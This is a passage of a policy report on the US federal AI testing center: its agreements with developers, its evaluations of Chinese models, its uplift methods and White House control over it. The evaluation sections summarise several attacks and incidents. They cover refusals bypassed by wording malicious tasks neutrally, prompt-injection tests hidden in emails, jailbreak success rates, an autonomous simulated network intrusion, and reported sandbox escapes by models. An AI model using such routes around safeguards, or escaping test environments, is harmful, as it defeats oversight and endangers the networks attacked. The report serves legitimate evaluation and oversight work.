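In early 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson confirmed that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The result of that review is not public. In May, a spokesperson told Axios that the center's own agreement with Anthropic was "ongoing", in an updated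 form.

### Coordination or parallel work

The taskforce probably does not coordinate NNSA's nuclear testing but runs alongside it. NNSA's work came first, and Anthropic's account of the classifier does not mention the taskforce. To get other developers to copy the method, Anthropic went to the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. The center's March slides list evaluations of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities but not nuclear ones, although nuclear and radiological security come first in the taskforce's founding list of security areas. One of Anthropic's system cards also separates nuclear risks from the company's red-teaming with the center, which it lists among the biological tests.

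The agencies could still have coordinated privately. NNSA's weapons laboratories belong to the taskforce, and their staff could have briefed the other members on what they learned from Claude. Anthropic had little reason to mention the taskforce when writing about its own product. But the events of 2026 also suggest that the agencies dealt with Anthropic separately, since the Energy Department put its dealings with the company under review while the center kept its agreement. If the taskforce had been managing both relationships, an official would probably have explained how they were related.

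The taskforce seems to coordinate more in hacking, biology and chemistry. The center gets the models and runs the tests, and other agencies can join in or comment. The members' knowledge overlaps more in these fields, and much of the work can be unclassified.

Testing AI models for nuclear risks separately keeps secrets among few people, and it meant NNSA didn't have to wait for a committee to form. But NNSA's partnership with one company doesn't reveal how another company's model would do, while a taskforce with access to several developers could compare their models under the same conditions. Experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops considered the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities the most serious outcomes, and thought an attacker's main obstacle was getting the material, not learning how to use it. If they are right, much of the danger lies in a model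 that helps people find weak points in a site's fences, staff and computer networks. NNSA, CISA and the NSA all know a good deal about this, so a joint assessment would be more useful than a test of the model's knowledge of bomb design.

### After June 2026

The last clear signs of the taskforce's activity are the statements of early May 2026, and it is unknown whether it has met since June 2026. Rescinding NSM-25 did not abolish the taskforce, because Biden had not created it. It could continue under Lutnick's instruction to coordinate with other agencies, which was still on the center's page in late November. But NIST does not name the taskforce on that page or in its list of AI news from early December.

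Some of the taskforce's members now also work together outside it. Under EO 14409, the NSA and CISA are building the classified cyber benchmark with Treasury. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The taskforce could give the director a second opinion, since it includes the center and several national laboratories with their own computer scientists, but the order doesn't require the director to ask for one.

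The White House has also formed a group that covers some of the same subjects as TRAINS. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, according to *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026). This is apparently the group described in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That group adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the President's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and the control and accountability of models.

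The new group does not appear to replace TRAINS, because its task is to settle policy within four months, not to test models year after year. It could still take up the same experts' time or recommend a different arrangement for testing. It may also lack some of the agencies it needs. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that CISA, a member of TRAINS from the start, was missing from public discussions of the group. Experts told him that the group could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure as a result.

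## Getting the models and testing them

The center gets models in two main ways. American companies give it access to their closed models under voluntary agreements, often before release, and it can download the models that Chinese companies make public. Nearly all the model evaluations it has published since 2025 are of Chinese models, so outsiders know less about its tests of closed American models.

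### What the companies agreed to

By May 2026, MeriTalk reports, the center had testing agreements with five American developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI were the original signers, and the center had renegotiated their terms. Meta, which also builds large models, was not among the companies named.

The agreements cover tests before and after release as well as other research, according to NIST. A test before release can lead the company to change the model or delay the launch. After release, testers can examine the version that customers actually use and try attacks discovered since the launch.

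Developers often reduce two kinds of safeguards for these tests. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the model itself, and system-level safeguards are separate programs around it, such as classifiers that read a conversation and block it. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared a Chinese model with American ones, the center tested three American models with the system-level safeguards off but the trained refusals in place. Someone who stole a model's weights could also remove the refusals, so these scores may slightly understate what the models could do in the worst case.

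In the same tests, the center's staff used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services and did not hold copies of them. This protects the companies' most valuable property, but a company can presumably cut off access at any time. Testers must also send their questions to someone else's computers, though the agreements allow them to use a classified setting for sensitive questions.

The companies keep most of the important decisions. NIST described the product improvements that follow from testing as "voluntary", so a developer can release a model unchanged after a worrying result. NIST's announcement contains no minimum testing period, no list of models that a company must submit and no penalty for withholding a model. It is also unclear who decides whether to publish a result. EO 14409 provides for voluntary access of up to 30 days, but the center's agreements have no publicly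 known equivalent.

Five competing companies may have been willing to sign because the agreements impose few obligations and give them free testing by people who may know things about foreign hackers that the companies don't. But an "agreement" can mean anything from months of work on an unprotected model to a few days with a nearly finished one, and the public can't tell which a given company has provided.

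### Models that anyone can download

The center can test an open-weight model without anyone's consent. To evaluate GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, center staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on the center's own cloud servers. Because they did not use Z.ai's online service, the company could not see the questions or serve the testers a specially prepared version.

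A model that evaluators run themselves can perform worse than the developer's version if it is badly configured. The center's staff used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published scores on two tests before relying on their own results. They also warned that testing the online service might have given different results, especially on safeguards, because a company can add filters to its service that a downloaded copy lacks.

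These tests come too late to change the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI finished its work on July 8 and published the findings on July 17 (CAISI, 2026), when the model had already been available to download for a month. Users can also strip out an open-weight model's safety controls and retrain it for their own purposes, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out.

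### From joint tests to Chinese models

The institute first tested American models in 2024, when it evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with a British partner. Both models are long out of date, and the tests matter mainly because they set a pattern that the center still follows. Testers run a new model and several older ones on the same tasks, report how they compare, and leave the release decision to others. NIST lists no later published evaluation of an unreleased American model among the center's updates.

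Public reporting turned to Chinese models in September 2025 with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested several models from DeepSeek, whose products were spreading quickly around the world, and found that they trailed American models in performance, cost and security. It also found that the models' security weaknesses and censorship could pose risks to software developers, consumers and national security. Two months later, CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

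### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its main finding was that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The testers used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

To combine the results, the center borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model i gets an ability score θᵢ, every task j gets a difficulty score δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

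p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The center fits all the scores together to match the observed successes and failures as closely as possible, then converts the abilities to a points scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore have odds of about three to one, or a 75% chance.

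The eight-month figure comes from finding the American model with a similar score, GPT-5, and counting back to its release. DeepSeek's own results were much more favorable, with V4 Pro close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the gap depends heavily on the choice of test. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of the center's mathematics benchmarks and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It fell well behind on three others:

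- 32% against 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard hacking puzzles
- 44% against 60% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language
- 46% against 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning

A developer that picks its own benchmarks will prefer the ones its model does well on. To address the same concern about its own choices, the center fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also kept PortBench private and used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen, so V4 Pro's training data is unlikely to have included those tasks. These steps make the center's result more believable than DeepSeek's, though outsiders can't check a score on a private test by rerunning it.

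The hacking score is weaker than it looks because the center ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 puzzles and estimated its results on the rest with the same statistical method. Hacking counted for a fifth of the overall score, and this was the only hacking benchmark reported for the model, so that fifth depends partly on an estimate. The overall figure of eight months is not the most useful one in the report for national-security readers, who may care about hacking and very little about high school mathematics.

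The center also found that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare their costs. In September 2025, by contrast, the center had counted cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses. Price affects security indirectly, because it influences which models companies build into their products and how many attempts a hacker can afford.

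### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 has a separate chapter and ability score for hacking. The center found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its hacking skill was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The table shows the scores that differ most between models, in percent.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond | PortBench |
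|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not available | 32 (estimate) | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 | 80.1 |

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is the most relevant of the three to national security. A model receives a copy of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, containing a known flaw. It also receives the patch for that flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones reached across all 41 flaws. The milestones range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

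ExploitBench gives the model the location of the flaw, so it tests whether the model can exploit a flaw but not whether it can find one. This may be why other testers were more impressed with GLM-5.2. Axios reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it level with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. A model could be excellent at both and still struggle to turn a flaw into a working attack.

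UK AISI supports the center's reading. It also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but on longer simulated attacks the model was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. These results put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models UK AISI measured in 2025.

A gap measured in months can hide a large difference in skill, however. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only about two months after Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview reached more than two and a half times as many ExploitBench milestones as GLM-5.2. The ranking among American models also changes with the test, which a single ability score doesn't show. GPT-5.5 was ahead of Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles but well behind it on ExploitBench.

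The center first tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 plainly malicious requests, such as requests for help with sabotage, and the model refused most of them. The center then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated bad purpose, and it never refused in up to 300 turns of work. A hacker who describes the job neutrally would therefore get help. The center noted that its results show only how easily someone can misuse the model by choosing the right words, and that a user with a downloaded copy can remove the refusals altogether.

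It also tested whether an attacker could hijack GLM-5.2 while the model was working for someone else. The testers had the model handle simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid an attacker's instructions in them. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American models.

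Small choices of method can change these scores. On the mathematics tests, the center used a special instruction that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. On the agent tasks, every model worked within a fixed limit on text, so the scores reflect what a model can do within that limit, and a well-funded attacker could get more out of the same model. The center published these conditions with the results, so readers can judge how much they matter.

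GLM-5.3 followed two months later. Z.ai announced it on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The center published its assessment on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

The most detailed account of GLM-5.3's safeguards comes from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a rival product and has argued for caution about releasing such models, so its choice of techniques deserves some suspicion. But the center's own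 finding about GLM-5.2 supports the same conclusion.

### Kimi K3 and the second round of joint testing

In July 2026 the center worked with the British institute again, this time on a Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after Moonshot AI released the model as a service and four days before the planned release of its weights. Officials therefore had a warning before people could download the model, which was unusual for an open-weight model.

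Starting early limited the testing. The testers ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. They called the assessment preliminary and gave that score a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never reached the last and most serious milestone, running arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the same report GLM-5.2 scored 24%, up from 21.4% two weeks earlier, an increase larger than the center's stated margin of 0.9 points. The agencies did not explain the change, which may come from a difference in settings. Small gaps between models in different reports therefore call for caution.

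The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, the strongest American models reached step 28.5, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven of theirs.

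That single success is probably the most important result for national security, because anyone would soon be able to download the model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small and poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They noted that nobody was defending the simulated network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a route to the end existed. A real company's network might have no such route, or the company might notice the intruder after a few steps.

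Unlike in 2024, the US and British institutes were now jointly assessing a foreign company's model, and its developer had no evident part in the work.

### How an uplift study works

None of the tests so far includes a person trying to do something with the model's help. For biological and chemical weapons in particular, officials want to know the uplift, or how much further a would-be attacker gets with a model than without it. The center published its draft on how to measure uplift, SP 2400-801, on November 24, 2026, and people can comment until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

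An uplift study resembles a drug trial. Suppose researchers recruit 200 people with no laboratory training and set them a harmless task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. They randomly assign the people to two groups of 100, which may both use the internet, but only one of which may also use the model. Experts who don't know who had the model then judge each person's work against a standard fixed in advance.

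In this invented study, 20 of 100 people succeed without the model and 32 of 100 succeed with it. The uplift is 12 percentage points, and the success rate is 1.6 times as high. But chance could produce this difference, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 24 points. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 18 points, and the researchers could be fairly sure the model helped. Finding and supervising 800 people is expensive, and a new model may replace the one in the study before they finish.

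The result also depends on what the first group may use. If its members have only textbooks, the model will look very helpful, but much of the difference may come from the internet. If they have last year's model, the study measures what the new one adds. It is also hard to stop people from using an AI system at home when the study lasts several weeks.

The choice of participants matters just as much. Trained biologists might succeed 70 times out of 100 without the model and 72 times with it, an uplift of 2 points, while the same model would give beginners an uplift of 12. The relevant figure for an official depends on whether the likely attacker is an amateur or a well-staffed group.

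Small improvements can add up over a long task. If a project has five steps and a beginner has an 80% chance at each, the chance of completing all five is 33%, assuming the steps are independent. Raising the chance at each step to 90% raises the overall chance to 59%. A study of one step could therefore miss most of the effect. On the other hand, a harmless substitute for the real task might leave out the step that defeats most attackers.

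The center does not appear to have published an uplift study of its own. The draft suggests that the center expects more such studies, and common practices would make it easier to compare different teams' results.

### Chemistry and biology without volunteers

Because uplift studies are slow, testers mostly use question sets for chemistry and biology. The center asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and recorded how often the model answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models in the test and gave more relevant detail. The center did not grade whether the answers were correct, so the result measures only the model's willingness to help.

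DualChem, the center's first benchmark with Scale, a company that builds tests and other infrastructure for AI, measures accuracy. It has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and planning how to make them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts chose questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose, because earlier benchmarks had focused on openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

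The models did better on chemistry than on judging risk. Their assessments of how serious a question was often differed from the experts', and they usually answered even when they had identified its potential for misuse. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern.

Sehwag also said that the team wanted to learn how much uplift a beginner could get. DualChem measures this only in part, because it scores the model alone. A model that is right two thirds of the time could be very useful to a chemist, who would spot many of the errors, but a beginner might follow a wrong answer and fail. Only a study with people would show which effect is larger.

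Scale and the institute announced their partnership in February 2025, so their first benchmark took about 20 months. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also prevents independent chemists from checking them. Scale also has a business interest, since it told FedScoop it could build similar tests for the government in any other field.

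### What outsiders can see

The center had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and published about half a dozen reports. One report may cover several models, so the two numbers are not exactly comparable, but most of the work was clearly unpublished. After the White House limited the center's public reports in June, the center still published three assessments of Chinese models by the end of September.

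Those assessments are also the best public source on the center's tests of American models. As a comparison for GLM-5.2, the center published scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in areas such as hacking and software engineering, with their system-level safeguards off. For biology, it compared how often models answered with their ordinary safeguards on, so the results show little about what American models could answer without them.

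Outsiders know of some tests, such as the likely US test of OpenAI's o3 and the center's red-teaming of an Anthropic model, only from company documents. Companies decide what these documents include, so a company can reassure customers by naming the center as a tester without publishing what the center found.

The rest of the testing is not public. NIST has said that some of the 40 evaluations were of unreleased advanced models, but it did not name them. Anthropic has not published NNSA's findings on Claude, and the results of the NSA's new hacking benchmark are classified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a government tester has ever advised a company against releasing a model, or whether the company followed the advice.

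## Who receives the results and who controls the center

A finding about a closed American model usually goes to the developer first. OpenAI had the results on o1 before it released the model, and a company can use such findings to make changes before launch. Z.ai had no agreement to receive results from the center, so it probably learned of the findings on GLM-5.2 when NIST published them on its website.

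In a June 26, 2026 letter to the White House, Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, noted that EO 14409 lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments from the classified hacking benchmark with developers and researchers (Budd, 2026).

Officials can also respond to a finding by asking a company to change its model. In August, five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) asked six senior officials what legal authority the government had for such requests, particularly when officials raised the prospect of export controls, and how it recorded the requests. If officials make these requests by telephone, the public may never learn that a test led to a change.

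Other agencies can see results by joining a test or through the TRAINS taskforce. The institute's duties under NSM-25 to report to those agencies and the White House ended in June 2026. The White House now gets its information through personal contact with the center's officials, who have no known obligation to put anything in writing.

The public comes last, and depends on what NIST posts or what a company chooses to include in a system card.

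### The June 2026 limits on publication

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out EO 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and describes a White House fight over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described the instruction as an order to stop. "Pause" fits later events better, because the center published again within six weeks.

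The administration does not appear to have explained the instruction publicly. The Journal's headline linked it to growing national-security concerns. Caution is sensible because a report on an unreleased model could reveal a company's secrets or show a foreign intelligence service which model is worth stealing. Officials may also have wanted to keep the center and the NSA from each publishing a verdict on the same model.

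These reasons don't fit well with what the center later published. Its September assessment identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable model that anyone can download, which could help a hacker choose a tool. A report on a closed American model would help that hacker less, since the developer can block an account. The limits make more sense as a way to protect American companies' products or to keep the center out of the NSA's new area of responsibility.

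Budd, a member of the President's own party, objected to the restriction. He wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and asked them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical, but argued that open results help outside researchers build better tests and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He addressed Cairncross and Kratsios and merely copied Commerce Secretary Lutnick, which showed who he thought could lift the restriction.

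### What the center published afterwards

NIST lists five items from the center since the reported instruction. The list gives no dates, but four of the items are dated elsewhere. The remaining item, on practices for handling incidents, appears between the GLM-5.3 item and the uplift draft and uses the center's newest name, so it probably came out between September 29 and November 24.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Kind |
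|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| July 23 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI | Chinese model |
| September 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese model |
| Probably between September 29 and November 24 | Practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation | Guidance |
| November 24 | Draft on measuring uplift | Testing method |

These dates show a 38-day gap in publication after the instruction, followed by three assessments in the next two months. An Associated Press story of November 8, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research", which is wrong as a description of the whole period since June.

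The story is more accurate if "research" means reports on American models. The center has published none of those since June, although its comparison with GLM-5.2 included some scores for American models. But it had not published an evaluation of an unreleased American model since 2024, so the June instruction cannot explain most of that gap. The story also appeared during a lull in publishing, 52 days after the last model assessment and 16 days before the uplift draft.

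The reporter may also have generalized from a narrower complaint. According to the story, Congress asked about the missing reports in August. On August 13, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick why the center had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna quoted the center's Kimi K3 assessment from three weeks earlier, so he knew the center was still publishing. He was asking about the missing results on propaganda and censorship, a subject that Trump had directed the center in his Action Plan to research and, "as appropriate", publish.

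Khanna also asked for an explanation of the blocked reports, the changes of director and the removal of documents about the center's testing agreements with companies, and wanted answers by September 1. Ten days earlier, the five senators had asked which agencies and officials decide whether a model is too risky, and what role the center plays. They gave the administration 30 days to send an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. No answer to either letter appears to be public.

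### Money and directors

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, 40 specialists would use the entire budget and leave nothing for computing, a large expense for an office that runs big models on its own cloud servers.

Some people in both the administration and Congress support spending more on the center. At a House hearing in early 2026, Kratsios told Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. Kratsios added that the government struggles to recruit people who can test models because companies pay them much more. In April, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote in support of 2027 funding for NIST and the center, citing NIST's century of work on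 technical standards. OpenAI, which would benefit from better government testing of its products, has also asked policymakers to give the center more money.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, who lasted four days by Khanna's count. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns lost the job after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in open dispute with that company. A Commerce official instead told The Daily Signal that the department decided on someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process.

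Both accounts could be true, since the department may have changed its mind because the White House objected. Burns's time at Anthropic was publicly known, so Commerce either did not check whether the White House would accept him or checked with the wrong people. If the Post's account is correct, the White House could overrule the department on the center's most important appointment months before anyone reported a new chain of command.

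The next director, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), but the passage The Daily Signal quoted from the department's April introduction called Fall "the next Director" and didn't mention a temporary appointment. Khanna's letter describes Fall as another victim of the White House. The department confirmed his resignation but did not indicate that anyone had forced it.

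Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became the center's acting director when Fall left. He had become director of NIST less than three weeks earlier. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so on November 8, nearly sixteen weeks later. An acting director who also runs NIST has limited time to argue with the NSA about access to a model or with the White House about a report.

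### The line to the White House

Formally, the center's director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary. The same person is currently both director and head of NIST. But according to a report by the news site The Information that Reuters relayed on October 12, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross around April 2026 to co-manage the center. Burns lost the director's job that same month, and the instruction on publishing came about two months later, so the White House was already involved in the center's affairs when both happened.

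According to the October report, the administration planned to go further by moving three unnamed senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited coordination problems with Commerce and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

Four weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office that the story did not name. This is probably the same arrangement. The word "informally" suggests that the center still belongs to Commerce and that no order has changed its legal position. But White House staff could ask to see a result or to delay its publication without leaving a document that Congress could request.

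In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the force's work includes cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and the way AI companies report breaches, all of which overlap with the center's duties. The force has no known authority over the center, but it could recommend that the center move or that another agency take over its testing.

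In September, Trump's order on "super intelligence" renamed the center but did not change its place in the government. Around the same time, leading AI companies made a voluntary safety pact with the administration. Trump told reporters at a lunch with technology executives that there should be "tremendous self-regulation" and that the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep their promises. The center has the skills and company contacts to do some of this checking, but nobody appears to have given it the job.

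### Would closeness help or hurt?

One argument for having the center report to the White House is that it is weak at Commerce. EO 14409 does not name it, and PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* notes that the White House also left it off the list of agencies developing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. That omission is hard to justify on technical grounds, because the center's staff spend much of their time measuring how well models exploit such flaws. If the center reported to the White House, its officials would see Cairncross every week and have a better chance of being consulted next time.

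Commerce Secretary Lutnick's influence apparently did little to help the center. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) listed him among the people running AI policy, days after he had signed the letter that led Anthropic to take two models offline. News that the center could no longer publish freely broke the same week as that letter. Lutnick may have agreed with the restriction or had other priorities.

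This closeness might also bring the center more money. Kratsios has said publicly that the center needs more funding, and as one of its managers he now has a direct interest in getting it. There is no sign yet that its budget has grown.

Critics quoted in the Associated Press story fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Their best evidence is the instruction to pause public reports. If the Post's account is right, Burns's removal is further evidence, because a technical office lost its director over a former employer. Cairncross's office also refused to hand over key documents about the still unpublished testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and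 Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that the administration's openness to outside interests has undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

None of this evidence shows that anyone has changed a result. The known interference concerns who runs the center and what it may publish. Outsiders could check an altered score for a Chinese open-weight model by running public tests on it, but they would probably never learn of a suppressed report on an unreleased American model.

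Political pressure could also work against a company. The administration favors self-regulation and may not want bad news about American models in general, but it has fought Anthropic over military use of its products, and its officials might welcome a harsh finding about Claude. A developer on bad terms with the White House would have good reason to worry about who sees its unreleased model.

### Trust in a Commerce laboratory

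That worry is the main argument for keeping the center firmly inside NIST. Budd wrote that NIST's experts had become a "trusted resource" for leading developers, and the House members called the laboratory "trusted and impartial". These are politicians' opinions, but the companies' behavior supports them. Five competitors signed testing agreements with an office that could not force them to, and Anthropic kept its agreement while the Pentagon was trying to drive it out of government work.

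Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, after the agreements were made, which may have weakened that trust. NIST's impartiality also rests more on custom than on law. A Commerce Secretary can rename the center and change its mission with a press release, so the Associated Press overstated its independence by calling it an "independent division" of Commerce. Moving it to a more independent agency might not solve the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court rulings, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have reduced the independence and expertise that federal agencies can bring to neutral technical oversight.

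The Federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI developers, so that a company could not choose a friendly one. Companies that opt in would pay for the system through fees. Assigning auditors would address one conflict of interest, but companies could still decline to join, as they can with the center's voluntary agreements. Caroline Siegel Singh, one of the proposal's two writers, also criticizes the new reporting line in the Associated Press story, so the two sources are less independent than they seem.

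Which department houses the center probably matters less than what it must disclose. Officials stopped its public reports while it was still formally a Commerce office. A duty to publish, with exceptions for classified information and trade secrets, would do more to keep its findings public than restoring the old chain of command. A small budget would limit its work under either arrangement.

### Bills and letters

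Congress could impose such a duty by putting the center into law. The known attempt is Obernolte's Great American AI Act, which would formalize the center within the Commerce Department to work on evaluation and standards. FedScoop called Obernolte the bill's sponsor, but in the hearing transcript published by Tech Policy Press the bill was still "forthcoming", so it had no number at that point. No law establishing the center appears to have passed by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

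A law like this would make it harder for a president to close or move the center. It would not guarantee a larger budget, because Congress sets spending separately each year. It would protect the center's reports only if it included rules on publication.

To address a different problem, the five senators who wrote in August called for legislation that sets a framework for evaluating frontier models, with public standards that companies and customers can understand. In the meantime, they asked about companies' right to present technical evidence and appeal restrictions, and whether independent experts could help with the government's benchmarking. They argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers toward Chinese models, a concern that Republicans could easily share.

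The clearest request about the center itself came in an October 13 letter to Clayton and Kratsios from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees Commerce, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked the administration to give the center the budget and technical expertise to keep up with frontier models. They also wanted the center and the Energy Department's laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national-security risks, and qualified private testers to add to that work.

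The senators were responding partly to reports of models escaping sandboxes, the closed computer environments where developers test them. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that they wanted agencies to test more rigorously for this behavior. Such testing would bring back some of the work on "system autonomy," which Lutnick left off his list of risks in 2025.

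Cantwell and Rounds did not address the October letter to Lutnick, who is still formally in charge of the center. They wrote again on November 17, this time to Clayton alone, in a letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). They urged the Super Intelligence Force to bring together NIST, CISA, the national laboratories and AI developers to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks. NIST would write guidance, evaluation methods and standards for AI tools that find and repair software flaws, and CISA would help operators of essential services adopt them. The force, which is led by the head of the intelligence community, would therefore help set the agenda for NIST, a civilian laboratory at Commerce.

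## Whether the State Department's arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus were drawn in

No public document shows that the State Department's arms-control and nonproliferation officials ever helped the center test a model or received any of its unpublished results. A test showing that a model can help people make chemical weapons would matter to the diplomats who look after the treaty banning them. The department as a whole was clearly involved in AI, because both Biden and Trump gave it work on the subject.

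### Kinds of involvement

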